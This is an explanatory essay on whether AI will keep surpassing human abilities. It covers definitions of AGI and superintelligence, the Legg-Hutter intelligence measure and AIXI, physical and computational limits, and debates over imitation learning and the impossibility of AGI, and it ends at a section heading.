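# Whether AI will keep surpassing human abilities without end, and how expecting it to changes what people do

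## What the question asks and the main answers to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes human thought. Since the 1990s, AI systems have overtaken people at one activity after another. They beat the best human chess players in 1997 and the best Go players in 2016. During the 2020s they caught up with people in parts of driving and code writing, and in 2026 they reached the frontier of mathematics. In *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, Lin (2026) asks, "Why should mathematics be different?" The same question applies to every activity in which people still lead. If none of them is different, machines will eventually surpass people at everything. People's expectations may matter too, since someone who expects machines to outdo them may welcome, fear or regulate those machines differently from someone who does not.

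Much of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from ambiguous wording. "Will it end?" can be read in at least three ways, and "surpass humans" in even more.

### Three kinds of end point

One possible end point, where AI stops surpassing humans, would come when the best humans no longer lead in any ability. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a strict test for this state. To meet it, a machine working alone would have to do about as well as the same machine working with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence" but choose not to build on the idea, partly because people would still have to steer such a machine towards results they find worthwhile.

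AI can also stop pulling further ahead of humans on a single task when its performance reaches the ceiling, the highest level possible for any human or machine. Or development can stop, either by choice or because money, chips, energy or training data run short. Genewein and colleagues list all of these among the possible bottlenecks. They also list pressures that might overcome them, such as rivalry between countries.

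Whether machines surpass people at a task, whether the task has a ceiling, and whether progress continues are separate questions. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so no computer can beat a careful ten-year-old. Improvement at the game ended long ago without machines surpassing careful human players. In mathematics, a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still improve without limit, because there are always more theorems to prove and, by results from the 1930s, no single procedure settles every mathematical question. But if a government banned the training of stronger theorem provers, progress would end with many theorems unproved, and perhaps with people still ahead in some part of the subject. So a person can say without contradiction that machines will pass everyone at mathematics, that mathematics has no ceiling, and that progress might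 stop next year.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

Most claims that machines have matched or passed people rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay named after a headline in the journal *Nature*, questioned the headline's claim, pointing out that the evidence was a set of scores on particular benchmarks. A test called "reading comprehension" may measure only part of that ability.

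Human level means performance equal to that of people, so a useful definition must specify which people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, using the same tasks, instructions and tools. They would then report what share of the sample the machine beats in each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample in each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile matches almost everybody in the sample, but this doesn't show that it matches the best people alive, whom any practical sample will probably miss. The available tests are not yet good enough to carry out the proposal fully. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in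 the benchmarks for attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks are public, so a system may have been trained on the answers.

Superhuman means better than the best human at the task named. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a scale that ranks systems against skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces this scale, on which "competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th, while "superhuman" requires outperforming every human. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs behind the 1997 and 2016 dates, are listed as virtuosos, so beating a champion in a match is apparently not enough to count as superhuman. The superhuman examples include AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish.

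Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) set different levels of human ability as the standard. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Genewein and colleagues use a modest definition, in which an AGI performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues plan for a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Legg is an author of both papers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for systems that do roughly all intellectual work at expert level or beyond. A forecast of when AGI will arrive can therefore be right under one of these definitions and wrong by many years under another.

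The next step is superintelligence, a system that outperforms people, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe such a group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

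Genewein and colleagues limit the humans to tools from a fixed year because better instruments and education would otherwise keep raising the standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor instead count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so progress in AI often raises human ability too. Machines have already surpassed people at many tasks if the people's tools are held fixed, but if all tools count, machines surpass people only where a human working with AI adds nothing to the AI, which is close to the obsolescence test.

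Whether AI surpasses humans at forecasting can depend on which group of people it is compared with. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that predicts real-world events. On a public test called ForecastBench, its measured error was slightly lower than that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. On another set of questions, it was less accurate than the prediction-market price, which pools the bets of many traders. The second set was harder, which makes the two results more difficult to compare.

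Whether AI surpasses humans also depends on the conditions of the contest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. When the researchers capped the AI's reply speed and length at levels typical of the debaters, its advantage fell to a statistically insignificant 0.0 percentage points. The AI could be described as a superhuman persuader or as a human-level persuader that writes faster and at greater length. The capped result is relevant to judging the quality of the AI's arguments, but not to judging the risk of mass manipulation, because a manipulator would have no reason to apply the cap.

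Some researchers would stop measuring AI against humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities rather than a universal one, and argues that the most capable machines need not have the same abilities. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new skills, whether or not people have them. This may well be a better way to track AI progress, but it is less useful for understanding how people react to AI, because jobs and pride depend on the comparison with humans.

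### Four answers

Legg and the mathematician Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of Genewein, are among those who expect AI to progress far beyond human abilities. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems are counted. In their view, progress will eventually be stopped by diminishing returns or by hard limits such as the speed of light and the existence of problems that no program can solve. The top of their scale is an ideal agent with the best possible average score over all computable tasks. No computer can run that agent exactly, so real machines could keep approaching it without ever reaching it. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call "no human ceiling", when they plan safety measures.

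Physics and mathematics can show that such bounds exist, but they are much less useful for predicting where progress will slow. Genewein and colleagues concede that the bounds do not settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Better evidence on these questions comes from what happened in chess and Go after machines surpassed people, the trend in systems now in use and, with some caution, expert forecasts.

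Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between AI and human performance will stay small in many of the tasks that matter. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect few real-world tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. They don't expect it to do so in election forecasting, for example, because they believe trained teams already come close to the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they point to the slow work of building products, changing how organisations operate and satisfying regulators that must happen before a new ability has an economic effect.

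These two halves need different evidence. Head-to-head contests in forecasting and persuasion bear on the size of the gap. The persuasion result above is at least awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, although their prediction covered only persuading people to act against their own interest. Data on how firms and professions use AI bear on the institutional half, which could be right even if machines became superhuman at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress will stop. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of imminent superintelligence, disputes the whole view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the view's theses, including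 the idea that progress has strict speed limits.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that machines will never reach general human intelligence. They say AGI would require a predictive mathematical model of the human brain and nervous system, and that no such model is possible for a system that complex. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and rule out even the general intelligence of a crow. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues use computational complexity theory to argue that producing human-like cognition by training on data is intractable. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport says only that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible.

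A claim of impossibility depends mainly on its premises, so the evidence here is largely mathematical and philosophical. Victories in single fields do not refute it, since Landgrebe and Smith grant that AI succeeds "along certain narrow lanes". Tests of breadth are more relevant. The book is most open to challenge on language, because its claim that conversation machines are doomed to fail is hard to reconcile with a machine that out-argues elite debaters in conversation.

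A last group objects to treating the matter as a forecast, because they think it is up to people where the sequence ends. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep humanity safe from it. *Keep the Future Human* calls on people to block the development of AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. That call makes sense only if these systems are possible, so its supporters can agree with Legg and Hutter about what machines could do. Their view also resembles that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes AI safety discussions in San Francisco that focus on whether to deliberately slow or pause AI progress, though Smith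 doubts that this is the right debate.

The evidence here is about people, and comes from policy documents, surveys of what the public wants, and experiments on inevitability belief, which is the belief that AI will surpass people whatever anyone decides. If this belief makes people less willing to support limits on AI, it weakens one of the few things that could prove it wrong. An experiment can measure the effect on stated support, but it is much harder to find out whether public support could halt a race between companies and states. Genewein and colleagues think economic and political pressures may override any attempt to slow down.

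## Limits set by physics, logic and mathematics

Single tasks can have ceilings, and theorists have also asked whether intelligence as a whole has one. The best-known answer comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments and expresses this definition as a formula.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

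In this theory, an agent is anything that acts and receives observations in return. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a maze or a job. Each observation comes with a number called the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins while a player guesses the number of heads, earning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

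Legg and Hutter score an agent on every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. The agent's score is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

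where π is the agent, μ runs through all the environments, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect in each one, which by definition never exceeds 1.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but it takes longer to write down. An agent that predicts 10 will do better on average under these weights. Agents that can handle a wider range of tasks also score higher. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

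The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It starts with the weights above and updates them by the rules of probability as observations come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents can score higher in particular environments, but not on the weighted average.

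No computer can run AIXI, because doing so requires finding the shortest program that produces a given result. That means checking all the shorter programs, some of which run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if the lengths of the shortest programs were known, adding up every possible future would be infeasible in practice. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal step in intelligence.

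Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a real program could come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, so nearly all of the score depends on some finite number of early steps. A finite table of AIXI's choices for those steps would therefore score almost as well as AIXI itself. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody has a procedure for filling it in.

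It follows that there is no best machine. Every program falls short of AIXI, and for each one there is another that scores higher. By this measure, machines could keep improving forever while always staying below a fixed limit, with the gains eventually becoming tiny.

### Objections to the measure

The most damaging criticism of AIXI comes from a paper by Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other. This choice hardly matters for compressing data or predicting a sequence, because translating from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits to the program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI can have no such guarantee.

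An agent's actions determine what it gets to see. Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives a very high weight to a world in which any departure from some chosen policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts from this language follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never tries anything else, so it never learns that the penalty isn't real. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI settles the trade-off between exploring and exploiting automatically. This is true given its starting beliefs, but if those beliefs are bad enough, its best choice by its own calculation is not to explore at all. By choosing the language, Leike and Hutter can push AIXI's score close to the minimum, or make "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy.

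These languages are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, though they expected little effect among highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural, and one serious attempt to define it ended with a proof that the desired distribution does not exist. Every choice of language still gives an upper limit on intelligence, so this problem weakens claims about which agents are near the limit much more than the claim that there is one.

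Other critics doubt that the measure tracks anything people care about. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less (about a dozen characters of text) almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth would do better on Earth than universal AI, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by universal AI. Genewein and colleagues fairly reply that the comparison should give AIXI the same training data as its rival. Even then, a specialised system may win on a particular set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only once the set is broad enough.

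The score also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) observes that two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They argue that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but it means the measure can't be used to work out how intelligent a machine with limited computing power could become.

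*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) goes further and objects to rating software on its own, because what a program achieves depends on the hardware that interprets it and the world in which it acts. AIXI is an extreme case. It is not computable, so it does not appear in any of the worlds it considers and cannot represent itself as part of one. Real machines are physical objects, subject to physical limits that do not apply to AIXI.

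### How much computation physics allows

Genewein and colleagues list four physical bounds without giving figures. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, so a larger computer can do more things at once but needs longer to combine the results. The speed of light also rules out endless exponential growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be slow and cubic, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of travel time.

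Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, the bound is a few times 10⁴² bits. Both limits are so high that they are unlikely to constrain any computer engineers build.

Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. With that much power, a device at 300 kelvin could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

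Estimates of what the brain does are much lower. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing power would match the brain's performance. He measured this in floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in scientific notation. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating one signal's effect takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

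Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. These figures are very uncertain. Updating every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, would raise the starting figure to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. The branches of neurons may also do complicated computing of their own. But many neurons seem to carry the same information, so a model of groups of neurons might need far less.

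Ordinary chips erase many bits in each operation. If they erase a thousand, the Landauer limit would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts, 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure and 70 times the top of the main range. The limit applies only to erasing bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) covers reversible computing, which uses algorithms whose steps can run backwards. Such algorithms need not discard information at every step, so in principle they could do more work for the same heat.

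Present hardware is far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) estimates that computing gives off orders of magnitude more waste heat than the physical minimum, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on the Landauer scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". The brain is also orders of magnitude more efficient than today's AI. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to make such comparisons exact by deriving the minimum energy an intelligent system must use and how that minimum trades off against its output.

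But a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much as 50 million brains. In 2020, Carlsmith cited a supercomputer that performed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than the top of the main range of estimates for the brain. Carlsmith added that this did not make brain-like AI imminent, since the right software would still have to be created. Energy may therefore determine how fast AI grows and who can afford it, but these figures show no sign of a physical limit near human ability.

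### Waiting, measuring and chaos

More computation cannot replace every observation. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, and that experiments on organisms, economies or the weather can't go faster unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them. If a drug takes ten years to show its effect on lifespan, a system that thinks a million times faster than people still has to wait ten years to observe it. The system might avoid part of the delay by running many trials at once or finding an early sign that predicts the effect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that superintelligence can't be all-powerful because accurate predictions need reliable information, which is in limited supply.

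Measurements also have finite precision, which limits how long forecasts of chaotic systems stay useful. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/2) after t days. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches E, it stays useful for 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days. Measuring 1,000 times more accurately halves the initial error about ten times, and each halving adds two days, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. Measuring a million times more accurately adds about 40 days.

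*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from the conference of the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society, shows how small errors grow when a number is repeatedly squared and reduced by 1.9. Starting from 0.5, an error of one ten-billionth ruins the prediction after about 44 steps. In a further test, a million times more accuracy extended the useful forecast from 49 steps to 74. For three bodies moving under gravity, improving the precision from an atom's width to the smallest physically meaningful length made the forecast 5.6 times longer.

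The atmosphere is probably worse than the two-day example. There, small errors grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the error buys less time than the one before. If each bought half as much as the last, the total gain could never exceed a fixed number of days. A mechanism of this sort would explain the cap of 15 to 16 days on local forecasts that the paper cites, which would hold for any intelligent being whatever its instruments. (How close actual forecasts come to it is a separate matter.)

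The paper defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan accordingly. It infers from the mathematics of chaos that the abilities of superintelligent machines may "only be minimally, if at all, greater" than those of people. The mathematics is sound, but the inference does not follow from it.

One problem is the definition, because many abilities don't depend on long-range forecasting of a chaotic system. Proving a theorem, writing a program or designing a chip takes planning, but no error in a proof doubles every two days. Even in a chaotic world, an agent can often act without seeing far ahead. A pilot in turbulence cannot predict what the air will do in an hour, but keeps the plane level by correcting it many times a minute. Faster perception and better control could help a lot there, even if the agent could forecast no further ahead.

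A more basic problem is that diminishing returns show how much a machine gains by improving itself, but not where people stand on the same curve. For example, in the paper's chess experiment, the engine Stockfish searched from each of 100 starting positions to different depths. The researchers compared its choices with the best three moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions, about 17 billion. Beyond a certain point, extra searching hardly helped. Stockfish was as likely to find one of the best moves after searching 8 million positions as after a billion.

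But Stockfish already plays better than any human at the point where the curve flattens, so the curve doesn't support the idea that machines end up close to people. The test also compared Stockfish with itself searching for longer, which cannot reveal moves that Stockfish misses at every depth. The paper itself reports that AlphaZero, which works differently, "crushed" Stockfish in a match, so one program's plateau was evidently not the limit for chess. The paper replies that neural networks, the kind of program behind AlphaZero, also level off however long they train. That may be true of a single network of fixed size. But Genewein and colleagues report that performance has often kept improving along fairly predictable curves as networks are made larger and given more data and computing power, though they leave open how far this will go.

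The paper also concedes that small advantages can have large effects. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. Similarly, a trader who sees five seconds further ahead can dominate a market, and an accountant who finds 3% more tax savings will get the work. This comes close to giving up the conclusion, because if being "modestly better at predicting" means winning most of the games and taking the jobs, the edge is large for the people who lose. It still seems right, more narrowly, that no machine will be far ahead in long-range forecasting of chaotic systems, where people with good instruments are already near the limit of what can be predicted.

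### Problems that are too hard or have no general solution

Similar diminishing returns appear in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Suppose the only way to find the best schedule for n jobs takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a million times faster can then handle only about 20 more jobs in the same time, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If some important task has this form, even vast increases in computing power will make only modestly larger cases solvable.

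Genewein and colleagues point out that these bounds usually describe the worst case and that approximate methods often do well with far less work, which greatly weakens this argument. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through 500 towns, just one that is nearly as short. Many of the supposed limits are also conjectures. For example, nobody has proved that P differs from NP, which is the claim that some problems whose answers are easy to check have no fast method of solution. Genewein and colleagues also list, among recent products of AI, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain problems grows exponentially with their size. AI may therefore overturn some of these supposed limits, even if others constrain it.

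The limits from logic are proven. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". Either way the decider is wrong, so it cannot exist. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result a few years earlier. Any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute.

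*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) describes two separate limits on any agent that works by an algorithm. Gödel's theorem limits what the agent can prove, and chaos limits how far ahead it can predict. Ganguly does not claim new theorems, but the pairing is useful because added intelligence moves neither limit much. A more intelligent machine may prove more theorems and forecast somewhat further, but it still will not be able to prove every mathematical truth or predict indefinitely far ahead.

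These limits apply to people too if the brain works in a way that a computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can reproduce. Even if he were right, that wouldn't show that mathematicians use this physics to solve problems that machines can't. The theorems rule out only a single method that works in every case. Many individual programs provably stop, and many individual statements have proofs, so one prover can still be much better than another.

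### How far people are from the ceilings

Any machine with a fixed supply of matter, energy and time therefore has a ceiling. Ord calls the highest one the limit of intelligence itself, and notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could still lose a game stacked against it. But Ord warns against assuming that improvement would continue to that point. It could stall far lower, for instance because the best possible silicon chip or neural network falls well short of what physics permits.

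Whether progress looks endless also depends on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord's example is reliability. If a system goes from one mistake in 100 attempts to one in 10,000, its accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.99%, but the average run between mistakes becomes 100 times longer. As accuracy approaches 100%, the length of that run goes to infinity, so the same improvement looks limited on one scale and unlimited on the other.

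These limits don't settle how far machines could surpass people, because they apply to brains too. The room for improvement above the best people has to be worked out for each task. There may be very little in forecasting next month's weather, while in mathematics nobody knows of a limit just above the best mathematicians. Legg and Hutter could not place humans on their own scale. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

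## Whether progress would stop near the human level

Even if physics allows machines far more capable than the human brain, the way people build AI could make progress stall much earlier. Some researchers suspect that machines will reach roughly human ability and then stop improving. Others argue that machines will never reach human-level general intelligence, which would put the limit well below that level.

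### The case against a human ceiling

Shah and colleagues assume in their safety planning that AI won't stop improving once it matches the most capable human at a task. They support this with three claims. The first is that machines have already passed the best people at some clearly defined tasks, including chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence.

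Their second claim is that AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, though not very well. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 ranked at the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and beat people with doctorates on a test of graduate-level science. If this continues, general systems should become superhuman at more and more tasks.

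Finally, Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that AI would stop improving at the level of the best people, and found none. They admit that this is "somewhat anecdotal". A failed search is weak evidence, especially from people who work for a company that is trying to build AGI. But they also point out that superhuman systems often use methods very unlike human ones, so there is no obvious reason for human limits to apply to AI. The human level depends on human brains, lifespans and schooling, so it would be quite a coincidence if machines stopped there, unless something ties their ability to that of people.

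Digital systems also have advantages that grow as computers get better. Genewein and colleagues list six. An AI system can read several books in seconds. It can think faster, or along more lines at once, if it has more hardware. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can move from one computer to another. It can be copied exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. Copies can also directly share what they learn, by pooling the numerical adjustments that learning makes to each of them.

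Even if individual systems stopped improving, AI as a whole could keep progressing, because systems can be copied. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, someone who can run one copy of a system today could run 10 billion in ten years, more than there are people on Earth. Even if each copy were no cleverer than the median person, the group might achieve things that no human organisation could.

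Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much a group of AI copies can gain from working together. The gain probably depends on the task. Checking a huge program for errors is easy to divide up, but a game of chess isn't, and a million average players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world champion. Human groups also benefit from members who know different things, while identical copies may all have the same blind spots.

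### Learning from human examples

The imitation argument does tie machine ability to human ability. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. A perfect predictor would write as people do, mistakes included. This training doesn't reward the model for doing better than the people it learns from, so one might expect its ability to level off near theirs.

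Predicting human text can require more ability than writing it. A scientist writes down a result after seeing it, but a model predicting the paper has to work out the result from the description of the experiment. A single model also learns from specialists in every field, so it can have broader knowledge than any of them, though that doesn't make it better than the best specialist in a given field.

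A more important reply is that training doesn't have to end with imitation. DeepMind first trained its Go program on human games. A later version learned entirely by playing against itself and also became superhuman. Genewein and colleagues describe how this kind of learning works in AlphaZero. A neural network picks out promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search program uses this output to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network is then trained to pick the better move straight away, which improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. The program doesn't need human games because the rules determine who has won.

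Something similar works wherever a computer can check an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not anyone has thought of it before. Among recent AI results, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. Nobody had written this proof before, so no model could have copied it from human writing.

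The imitation argument is still a serious one for tasks whose answers can't be verified. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on verifiable rewards and that performance may plateau without them. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively training a model on its own output again and again leads to a plateau or even makes the model worse. The output has to be improved or filtered first, which usually takes human judgement for work such as essays or political advice. People can often recognise work that is better than their own, so human judges could probably help a model get some way past human ability, though how far is much less clear.

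### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests a deeper reason why learning from people might limit machines. Human text already contains human concepts, such as force and causality. On this view, today's models can absorb and recombine these concepts but can't form new ones from raw data. Lerchner thinks computation alone can never form new concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. Genewein and colleagues treat this "abstraction barrier" as a hypothesis. If it holds, an individual AI system might be faster and remember more than people but never get beyond their ideas.

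They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. The model would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to draw on. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

That seems right about a single model that can only read, but no single person did it either. Getting from Newton's predecessors to Einstein took more than two centuries and required many people, new instruments and many experiments. A fair test, which nobody has run, would give a large group of AI systems laboratories and plenty of time.

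The evidence from existing systems is mixed. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned patterns that no person grasps, and Shah and colleagues credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. That counts against the idea that machines can only recombine what people already understand. However, people chose the problem and defined what counted as a correct answer. The same is true of recent proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had already stated. A sceptic could accept these results and still ask for an example of a machine that introduced a fundamental new concept, as Newton did with universal gravitation.

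Computers' ability to take in so much data so quickly might even be a handicap in forming abstractions. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people have to form compact abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, while a machine that can send and receive huge amounts of data has less need to. Training on human writing seems to make up for this at least partly, since models can evidently reason with human abstractions.

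Overcoming the barrier might require AI systems that learn by acting in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues point out that such systems could propose new scientific laws as fast as computers run, but could test them only as fast as chemical reactions and living organisms allow. AI would then improve at roughly the pace of experimental science. That would slow progress, but experimental science has no obvious reason to stop at the human level.

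### Whether a mind can be modelled

Some critics think machines will fall short of human intelligence. *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019) ranks machines by what they can learn. It finds none at the two highest levels, creativity and human-like understanding, and draws the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable. If so, the most AI could do might be to support teams of people and machines. The article's evidence is that such teams had beaten the best chess programs. But that evidence can become outdated as programs improve, and the lack of creative machines in 2019 did not show that they were impossible.

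Landgrebe and Smith try to prove that AGI is impossible. They argue that nobody can build a predictive mathematical model of the brain, and that software could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain and nervous system. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but think modeling it would require a bigger mathematical advance than the invention of calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mostly on their claim that emulating the human nervous system is the only way to AGI, and that claim looks doubtful. DeepMind beat Lee Sedol at Go without modelling his brain. They would reply that Go is a narrow task and general intelligence is different, and they give reasons in their book for rejecting other routes to AGI. But language models are already fairly general, and nobody built them by modelling the nervous system.

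They also demand more prediction than a useful artificial mind needs. Chaos in the brain may well prevent anyone from forecasting a person's thoughts, but a machine can give a sensible answer in a conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Similarly, a weather model can't predict the actual weather more than a couple of weeks ahead, but it still produces realistic storms beyond that point.

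Landgrebe and Smith use their conclusion that AGI is impossible to rule out a "Singularity", in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. They argue that an AI that began this process would have to persuade people to help it with a series of very complex goals, which only an AGI could do. They overlook more gradual routes. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems already help to design chips and tune the training of other AI systems. None of these systems has to be an AGI, because people do the rest of the work.

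### An intractability proof and its flaw

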